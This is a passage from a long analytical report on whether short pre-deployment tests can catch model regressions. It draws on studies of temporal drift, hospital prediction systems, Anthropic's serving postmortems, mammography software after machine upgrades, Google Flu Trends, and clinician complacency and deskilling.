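Real crossings occur, though the clearest ones take a long time. Holzinger and Colletti trained several families of models on three dated collections and tested them on later periods. One collection has 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict each person's sex. Convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, scored about 93% on portraits from their training period and 79% on later ones. The smallest of the simple networks without this ability fell only from 69% to about 62%.

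The convolutional networks lost twice as many points but were still far ahead on average. They lost their lead only in the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models that best predicted star ratings at first also declined fastest, and the ranking eventually reversed. On scientific abstracts, the main families started within about a point of each other and declined by similar amounts. The paper averages over a few training runs without formal significance tests, and the model families differ in size as well as design. It warns that the most accurate model at training time is often the least durable. That warning deserves attention, but this evidence alone doesn't justify choosing the less accurate model for a hospital with a three-year horizon.

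In the suicide-risk study, by contrast, the method with the highest mean AUC on patients from its training year also had the highest mean AUC on 2020 patients when trained on older data. That method was the paper's own proposal and was designed to stay accurate over time, so the result shows that initial accuracy and durability can go together, but not that they usually do.

The ranking of language models can also depend on the period of the test data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 openly available models on 12 datasets sorted by date. One task was to assign scientific papers to subject categories. For each of 11 target years, a Llama model had the highest average score over all past years, but a Qwen model performed best in ten of those target years. The averages included older papers, on which Llama had been ahead. The dates in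 this study are those of the documents, so it doesn't measure how models age after release.

### The freshness advantage

A candidate model has usually been trained on newer data than the incumbent, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its design. In the loan study, the retrained model used the same algorithm and settings as the old one and gained 0.05 in AUC. A vendor that had also changed the algorithm could easily have credited the new algorithm with the whole improvement.

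Retraining the incumbent's design on the same recent data as the candidate, and testing it as a third version, separates the effect of newer data from the effect of the new design. If the incumbent makes errors on 11% of patients, the retrained incumbent on 10.2% and the candidate on 10%, then 0.8 points of the candidate's one-point lead come from newer data and only 0.2 from the new design.

Patients benefit from fresh data as much as from a better design, so the candidate's fresher data is a good reason to replace the old model. If the two versions degrade at the same rate, the candidate will keep its lead over the old incumbent. But the hospital could get most of that benefit by retraining the design it already has. If the candidate's error rises by 0.5 points a month and the retrained incumbent's by 0.2, the incumbent would overtake the candidate after about 20 days.

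For a fair comparison, both designs also need the same length of history. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (Song and Ding, 2026) compared 14 models on financial data and found that changing the length of the training history alone could reverse their ranking. A longer history reduces random error in what a model learns but includes more outdated data. In the simplest case, the best number of past observations for ridge regression under steady drift is about (2V/Q)^(1/3), where V rises with the noise in the data and the complexity of the model, and Q rises with the square of the speed of drift. Doubling the speed of drift shortens the best history by about 37%. A more complex model that is more affected by both noise and drift can beat a simpler one only within a middle range of history lengths, and sometimes not at all.

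Newer data are better only if the future resembles the recent past. Luu and colleagues' model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, about half the score of their model trained on 2015 tweets. This matters when an unusual period ends. A hospital's candidate model trained mostly on pandemic records could beat the older incumbent in a test during the pandemic and then do worse than it afterward. The useful comparison would be with the old incumbent, still trained on earlier records. Comparing the candidate with an incumbent retrained on the same pandemic records would not reveal the problem, because both models would have it.

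### Four hospital systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the closest real evidence to the hospital example. It followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Their models, input definitions, alert thresholds and intended uses stayed the same throughout. The number of predictions ranged from 68,000 for System D to 1.24 million for System A.

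The table gives each measure at validation, then in the first six months of use, then in all later months.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
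| D, scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

All four systems were well calibrated at validation, but their calibration worsened within months. The predicted risks became too extreme and, if Kopanitsa defines the intercept as above, too high on average. Most of the fall in AUROC came later, especially for Systems A and B, which lost only 0.01 in the first six months and another 0.03 to 0.04 after that. System D was a partial exception, losing 0.03 in the first six months.

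Kopanitsa also averaged the change in slope over different early periods and found a fall of 0.08 over the first three months, 0.11 over six and 0.14 over nine. Extending that trend backwards gives a fall of about 0.06 over the first month and 0.05 on the first day. This rough calculation from three overlapping averages suggests that part of the decline came with the move from validation data to live use, and the rest built up later. A single hospital could hardly have measured either part in a 28-day test. Even with six months of System A's predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.82 to 0.94.

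Kopanitsa then looked for conditions that changed along with the calibration slope. In the next table, a more negative number means a stronger link between a rise in the indicator and a fall in the slope.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
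| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Staff acknowledging or overriding alerts | −0.07 | −0.06 | no data | no data |

The decline was much more strongly associated with missing and late inputs than with patient demographics. For Systems A and B, missing data increased most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not yet completed. These increases came before or alongside the loss of calibration. The associations with staff responses to alerts were weak, and their confidence intervals included zero.

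Missing data and poor calibration can rise together without one causing the other. Each system has only 18 to 24 monthly data points, and any two quantities that drift steadily over the same period tend to look related. Kopanitsa's main pooled analysis adjusts for time, and the links between poor calibration and both missing and late data kept the same direction in all 12 alternative analyses. This makes coincidence less likely, but the data are observational and show only associations.

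Successful treatment prompted by the systems could also explain part of the decline, because a correct prediction looks too high when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. Systems A and B, which are meant to prompt such treatment, had the largest falls in slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but does not model it. The weak link with overrides doesn't rule it out, because a log of dismissed alerts does not record whether treatment worked.

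All four systems belong to one organisation, so the rates of decline may not apply elsewhere. The study's main limit for choosing between two versions is that it has no incumbent for comparison, so it shows degradation but cannot show a regression.

### Does drift favour the incumbent?

There is good evidence for the second premise of the argument against short windows, that conditions will change after the test, but the size of the effect varies widely. In Luu and colleagues' eight tasks, a gap of about five years lowered scores by as much as 40 points for predicting a politician's party and as little as one for predicting a restaurant rating. Researchers who study drift tend to choose data in which they expect to find it, so published results probably overstate its effect on a typical system.

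The third premise, that the change hurts the candidate more than the incumbent, has much weaker support. The loan and hospital studies cannot test it, because neither compares two competing designs as they age. Freshness usually favours the candidate. The best evidence for the premise comes from Vela and colleagues, whose neural network failed after a year while ridge regression held up on the same data. If a team had replaced the regression with the network for a small initial advantage, both a 28-day test and a six-month test would have supported the wrong choice.

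Thomas and colleagues predicted each month's scores for 19 models from the previous month's scores. The average error was 19.8% smaller than when they used the mean of all past months, but only 3.3% smaller once they removed the part of the error that all the models shared. The latest month's scores therefore mostly added information about how hard the data had become for every model, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. The model with the best long-run average was also the next month's best model more often than the previous month's winner was.

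With yearly instead of monthly periods, the improvement was 35.1% before removing the change common to all models and 25.5% after, so a larger share of the change affected some models differently from others. The latest year also predicted the next year's best model better than the long-run average did.

In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues compared language models trained on all past web text with models trained on only the last five years of it. Comparing them on the most recent year's text identified the better model for the following year in 97% of cases. With five-year-old general web text, the figure fell to 51%, about chance, but it stayed stable for biomedical and scientific text. The web result may partly reflect the experiment's design, since five-year-old text is at the edge of one model's training data.

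These results suggest that a sound comparison on recent data is often a good guide for the next year, but that its value over three or five years depends on the field. They do not justify favouring the incumbent by default, but Kopanitsa's results give the hospital a reason to check, before the test, how often the inputs that only the candidate uses arrive late or go missing.

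## Maintenance changes around an unchanged model

Inputs often arrive late or go missing because somebody has changed the equipment or software that supplies them. A laboratory replaces an analyser, an engineer rewrites a data pipeline, or a vendor moves its model to different servers. Maintenance changes like these can make a system's results worse while the model itself stays exactly the same. (The reverse can also cause trouble, as when a team replaces the model behind an agent's stored memory.)

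After such a change, the hospital has to decide whether to undo the change and whether to return to the old model. If a new data pipeline rounds every blood result to a whole number and reduces the accuracy of the old model and the candidate equally, the hospital should repair the pipeline. If only the candidate becomes less accurate, it has regressed, even though the model itself is unchanged.

### How often served models change

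Customers who use a language model on a provider's servers usually can't see maintenance changes. To look for these changes from outside, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves one particular model, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation.

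They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur independently at that rate, a 28-day test has a 94% chance of containing none, and three years of use has a 92% chance of containing at least one. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none in 6.9 endpoint-years.

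The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the servers, and it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The count probably leaves out many smaller changes. A fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred, or only long conversations, would hardly change the average reply to a single-letter prompt.

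### A small fault that grew

The most detailed public accounts of such faults come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They are the company's own explanations of complaints about its products, but they include dates, causes and some embarrassing details. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) begins with a routing error. On August 5, 2025, the software that assigns requests to servers began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs, of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers, and the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

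On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers. The change was not meant to affect answer quality, but it sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the original share.

A similar fault in the hospital would be almost invisible at first. Suppose the data pipeline garbles the blood results of 0.8% of patients, and the candidate makes errors on 20% of those patients instead of the usual 5%. Of the 2,000 patients in the window, 16 would have garbled results, leading to two or three extra errors, while chance alone moves the total number of errors by about ten. If a later change raises the garbled share to 16%, 320 of every 2,000 patients would be affected, with 48 extra errors. The hospital would probably notice these,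 but the test would be long over. Undoing the later change would still leave 0.8% of patients with garbled results.

Anthropic had far more data than a hospital, since even 0.8% of the requests to a widely used model is a large sample. Comparing answer quality between groups of servers could probably have revealed the error in its first days. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, partly to catch such errors.

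### A workaround that hid a second fault

The same postmortem describes a fault that had been present for months without visible harm. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Separate sampling code then discards the least likely tokens to avoid nonsense and picks one of the rest, usually at random in proportion to their probabilities.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its code for one type of chip, Google's TPU, occasionally discarded the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers.

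In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which becomes about 0.4004 when rounded to 16 bits. One step finds the highest of the unrounded probabilities and sets 0.4012 as the cutoff. The next step keeps only tokens whose rounded probability reaches the cutoff, so it removes the most likely token, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4012.

Engineers added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to the rounding mismatch, so they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, which began to affect users once it was removed. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method should have made mistakes only among the unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results with certain model configurations and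 batch sizes.

For about eight months, even a long test of the live system would probably have missed the fault, because the workaround was in place throughout. A test with the workaround switched off could have exposed the fault quickly, but only in a configuration that triggered it. Even then, the fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, saw complaints consistent with it on Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

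Hospitals have workarounds of this kind too. For example, a script written years ago to convert one laboratory's units may also delete duplicate results. A team that replaces the laboratory's software and retires the script will check that the units are right, but has no reason to check for duplicates.

### A fault that needed an idle hour

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which reads and edits a user's files over a long session. It normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning from the session, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a change made on March 26, 2026, meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program would delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then keep all new reasoning.

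A bug made the program delete old reasoning at every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. Sessions without a long break worked normally. After a long break, the model kept losing the record of its reasoning until the session ended, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An uninterrupted test never reaches the faulty state, however often engineers repeat it. After 1,000 uninterrupted sessions without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but that limit would apply only to uninterrupted sessions.

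An hour is far shorter than any evaluation window discussed here, so the length of the test was not the problem. Two unrelated changes made the fault hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. This suggests that a good review can sometimes replace waiting, though the company does not report how many false alarms such reviews produce.

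Other faults take longer to appear than the evaluation window lasts. Suppose the hospital's new software stores each patient's blood results for 30 days and then mishandles the records of anyone who stays longer. On day 28, no record in the new software is old enough to trigger the fault, and testing at more hospitals would not change that. But setting a test computer's clock forward by a month could expose the fault in an afternoon.

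### New software on old X-ray machines

The three faults so far were in the software that served a model's answers or managed its sessions. Changes to equipment can also alter the inputs before they reach the model, as happened in breast screening in northeast Scotland. Researchers tested Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), on images from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Mia scores each set of images, and a score above a fixed threshold means the woman should return for more tests. The share of women with such scores is the recall rate.

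With one threshold applied to the whole period, Mia's recall rate jumped on four X-ray machines, at a different time on each, although Mia had not changed. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software. The monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterward.

The different dates make it unlikely that a change in the women who came for screening caused the jumps, and so do the human readers' results. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and the readers' accuracy did not fall. The researchers were working with old images, so nobody was recalled because of Mia's scores. But if the screening service had replaced a human reader with Mia, the upgrade would have caused a regression.

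The remedy was to use a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With these thresholds, the overall recall rate was 13.0%, and Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. A 28-day test before the upgrade would not have revealed the jump. But the screening service could have found out when the upgrade was due and tested Mia on images from an upgraded machine first.

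A short test can be enough to reveal a problem when the equipment has changed before the test begins. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 sites in London, with initial thresholds based on images from about eight years earlier. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates were 6.7% and 10% for the remaining weeks.

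Kelly and colleagues attribute the high initial rates partly to newer X-ray machines, but the mix of cases and the habits of human readers had also changed. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the problem. The study lasted eight weeks, and the researchers would have liked more time to see whether performance stayed stable.

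Adjusting the threshold does not always fully restore performance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) examined one algorithm on images from three devices. Separate thresholds for each device cut the number of mammograms it flagged by nearly a third, but the algorithm alone still performed worse than the existing system of two human readers and a consensus conference.

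### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, an earlier and more famous model, depended on another Google product, the company's search engine. Google launched the model in 2008 to estimate, from counts of searches, the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from surveillance reports, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 CDC data points and kept the 45 that fitted best.

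With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms matched the flu data by coincidence. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside flu season. Google updated the model in 2009 and made few changes to it until October 2013.

From August 2011 to September 2013, the updated model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features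 could have increased the number of flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Google's search blog listed 86 changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

The usual explanation at the time was that news coverage of a bad flu season had alarmed the public. Lazer and colleagues reply that this can't explain errors that lasted more than two years, and that the model had handled earlier scares. Their own explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, because Google never published the 45 search terms. Their best evidence is that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the model's errors.

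They also found that a simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier reports was off by an average of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Replacing the simple forecast with Google's model would therefore have been a regression. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23 points, so the search data still contained useful information.

The CDC figures needed to detect this problem arrived within weeks. Regularly comparing Google's estimates with them would have revealed the run of overestimates well before 2013 and allowed Google to correct for it. Google stopped publishing current estimates in August 2015.

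### Why overlapping faults looked like noise

Both of Anthropic's postmortems describe several faults that overlapped or followed one another closely. The table includes three not discussed above. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic also deliberately lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and later added an instruction limiting the length of its answers.

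| Fault or change | Active | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From August 5, 2025; fix released in stages from September 4 to 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters in answers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Likeliest token dropped | Late August to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | Some requests |
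| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| New length limits in the instructions | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

In spring 2026, a user who kept the default effort setting and often took long breaks could have seen Claude Code get worse on March 4 and March 26, improve on April 7 and April 10, get worse again on April 16, and improve on April 20. A user who had chosen high effort and never took a break would have noticed nothing until April 16. The average over both kinds of user rises and falls much as it does in ordinary months.

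The routing error produced equally contradictory reports because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first one. Some users got one bad answer after another, while most got none. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one request misrouted.

A small fault is also hard to see in a total. Suppose 2% of users complain on a typical day, with a normal range of 1.5% to 2.5%. A fault that reaches 0.8% of users and makes an extra quarter of them complain adds 0.2 percentage points, and the resulting 2.2% is within the normal range. But if the company could sort the complaints by server, it would find that about 27% of the affected users had complained, compared with 2% of the others.

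Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. The company's benchmarks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could cause errors in individual steps without changing the final score much.

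Detailed records from users can show that a system's behaviour has changed, but they can't easily show whether the model or something around it is responsible. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file), and reported that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, notes that the symptoms in this audit closely match Anthropic's postmortem, though it does not confirm every claim.

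### Several weeks of tests that missed a fault

The last change in the table suggests that simply testing for longer is not enough. It involved the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no regressions, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026.

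While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction than without it. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. But the similar result for two models makes chance a less likely explanation. If the drop was real, the broader evaluations revealed it within days, while more weeks of the original tests probably would not have, because those tests did not measure whatever the instruction had damaged.

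The number of tasks matters as well as their variety. If an instruction lowers a model's task completion rate from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop takes about 3,800 tasks for each version of the prompt, by the formula used earlier, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Engineers can run that many in parallel without waiting weeks. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and soak periods (time for a change to run before full release) for changes that might make the model less capable.

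The lower default effort was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that it made answers slightly worse and waits much shorter. The company judged this a good trade, but many users disagreed. A longer test would have produced the same results, though asking a sample of users might have shown whether they cared more about quality or speed.

### Which of these were regressions?

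All three of Anthropic's regressions were in the product around the model, which would have worked better with the old code, setting or prompt. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Going back to an older model would not have solved most of the problems. The deleted reasoning and the lower default effort affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The length limits lowered scores for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they probably had little effect on which model was better.

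The length limits could still have misled anyone who compared the two models before and after the release. A user who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on April 16 received the new model and the new instruction on the same day, and might have blamed the model for harm the instruction caused. The hospital's test has a similar weakness, because nurses see the two versions' alerts in different fortnights. If a pipeline fault begins on day 15, patients may do worse in the second fortnight because of the fault rather than the candidate. The hospital can still compare the two versions' predictions fairly, since both score every patient throughout.

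The two serving faults are harder to classify. The approximate method for finding likely tokens failed only in some configurations, so switching models might have avoided the fault. Anthropic reports the routing error only for Sonnet 4. If an older model had no separate servers for long inputs, its requests could not have gone to them by mistake, and the error would count as a regression in Sonnet 4 as customers received it.

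Mia did worse than human readers under the same conditions, and Google Flu Trends did worse than a simple forecast, so replacing the readers with Mia or the forecast with Google Flu Trends would have been a regression. It is less clear how two versions of the same product would have compared. The researchers in Scotland ran only one version of Mia, so their results do not show whether an older version would have worked better with the upgraded machines.

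Maintenance changes therefore strongly support the second premise, that conditions will change, but give only mixed support to the third, that the change will hurt the candidate more than the incumbent. Unlike most drift, each maintenance change has a date and a person who made it, so the hospital could repeat a short comparison after each change to its own laboratory or data pipeline. For changes on the vendor's servers, it would need a contract requiring the vendor to announce them.

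## Changes in operator and user behaviour

People also change how they work with a system, but unlike maintenance changes, these changes rarely have a definite date. For example, nurses may stop checking on patients the alert did not flag, without anyone announcing it. *Operators*, such as nurses, radiologists and loan officers, supervise a system or act on its output. The people a system serves or scores, such as patients and loan applicants, can also change, either because someone acts on a prediction about them or because they work out what the system rewards.

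### Attentive reviewers can hide a worse model

Suppose a screening service uses a model to read every scan, and human reviewers check the scans that the model clears. The incumbent model misses 6% of scans that show disease, and the candidate model misses 8%. During the trial, the reviewers catch 90% of the misses, so 0.6% of diseased scans go undetected with the incumbent and 0.8% with the candidate. A year later, the reviewers catch only 60% of the misses, and the undetected shares rise to 2.4% and 3.2%. The gap has grown from 0.2 percentage points to 0.8, although neither model has changed.

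If reviewers catch the same share c of either version's misses, the gap in miss rates that reaches patients is (1 − c) times the gap between the models. The third premise of the argument against short windows is therefore easier to meet here than for drift, because the candidate only has to have a higher miss rate from the start, not a special vulnerability. If the candidate missed 4% of diseased scans instead of 8%, its advantage over the incumbent would also grow fourfold as the reviewers relaxed.

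Undetected disease rose by 2.4 points with the candidate, but 1.8 of those points would have occurred with the incumbent too, so retraining the reviewers would help more than switching back.

Attentive reviewers also make the gap harder to measure. By the formula used earlier, distinguishing 0.8% from 0.6% requires about 27,000 diseased scans per version, while distinguishing 8% from 6% requires about 2,500. The service can use the smaller sample if it saves the software's reading of each scan before a reviewer sees it.

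The comparison is even more misleading if reviewers are attentive only to the new version. They may have relaxed about the incumbent years ago and catch only 60% of its misses, but watch the unfamiliar candidate closely and catch 90%. The trial then shows uncaught miss rates of 2.4% for the incumbent and 0.8% for the candidate, so the worse model looks three times safer. It continues to look safer until reviewers catch less than 70% of its misses.

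### Complacency

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on how clinicians respond when software is wrong. In one, which measured something close to the catch rate in the example, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without software prompts. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. The same difference in catch rate at the screening service would double the gap between the two versions, from about 0.6 points to 1.2.

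Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced readers. Training may not be enough to prevent people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In another experiment, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. That experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

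Both mammogram experiments included far more software errors than would occur in a real service. They were also too short to show whether reliance grows over months, and the argument about short windows depends on that growth. Reliance may instead form quickly. If ten correct suggestions were enough for the radiologists to trust the software, a 28-day trial would already include most of the complacency.

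The largest trial in Sánchez's review, MASAI, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two people in 105,934 participants in Sweden. Complacent readers would be expected to miss more of the cancers that surface before the next screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-supported readers also found a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%). Some readers may still have become less careful, but not by enough to cancel the software's benefit.

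### Alert fatigue and staff turnover

Alert fatigue is a decline in how often staff respond to alerts, usually because so many are false. An outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed, covered 38,455 hospitalizations. According to Sánchez, about 88% of the alerts were false, or roughly seven for every correct one. A rate that high gives nurses good reason to stop responding, but it doesn't show that they did.

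The "doubled" candidate in the earlier table shows how fatigue could reverse a comparison. It flags 70 of the patients who deteriorate, compared with the incumbent's 30, but it raises five times as many alerts. If nurses are so overloaded that they answer only 40% of them, chosen more or less at random, they reach 28 of those patients, two fewer than they would reach by answering all the incumbent's alerts.

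Accuracy figures would not reveal this. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a model may keep its technical performance and still stop helping patients once its alerts no longer lead to action. The studies discussed here offer little direct evidence of fatigue. In the four hospital systems described earlier, alert overrides were only weakly linked to calibration, which does not show whether overrides became more common.

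Staff turnover could lower the catch rate even if no individual changed. As an invented example, suppose the screening service's original reviewers always catch 90% of the software's misses, while newcomers, who have never worked without it, catch 60%. If a third of the staff leave each year, about 70% are newcomers after three years and the average catch rate is 69%. The assumption that newcomers catch fewer misses may be wrong. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in their later independent examinations than conventionally trained doctors, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

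### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth called an adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

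The researchers compared examinations that the same 19 doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it.

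On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three points higher than on "off" days but about three points lower than before the software was introduced. A team that began its comparison after the introduction would have seen only the first difference. Either difference could be chance. But if the fall on "off" days was real, a holdback can mislead when the same people work with both versions, because the new version changes how they work with the old one.

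Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit of detection software in randomised trials. It probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. In one trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points, from 40.4% to 54.8%, which is more than twice the fall in the Polish study.

The software may not have caused the fall, either. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the software, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors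 with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. A change of habit on days without the software seems more plausible. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which is what chance would produce if those initial rates had been unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important measure, did not change.

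In a Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software is taken away. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
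|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with the software was statistically significant. Neither group showed a clear loss or gain after the software was removed. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes falls of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so it narrowly excludes the Polish estimate of a 31% fall. The study ran from 2021 to 2025, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

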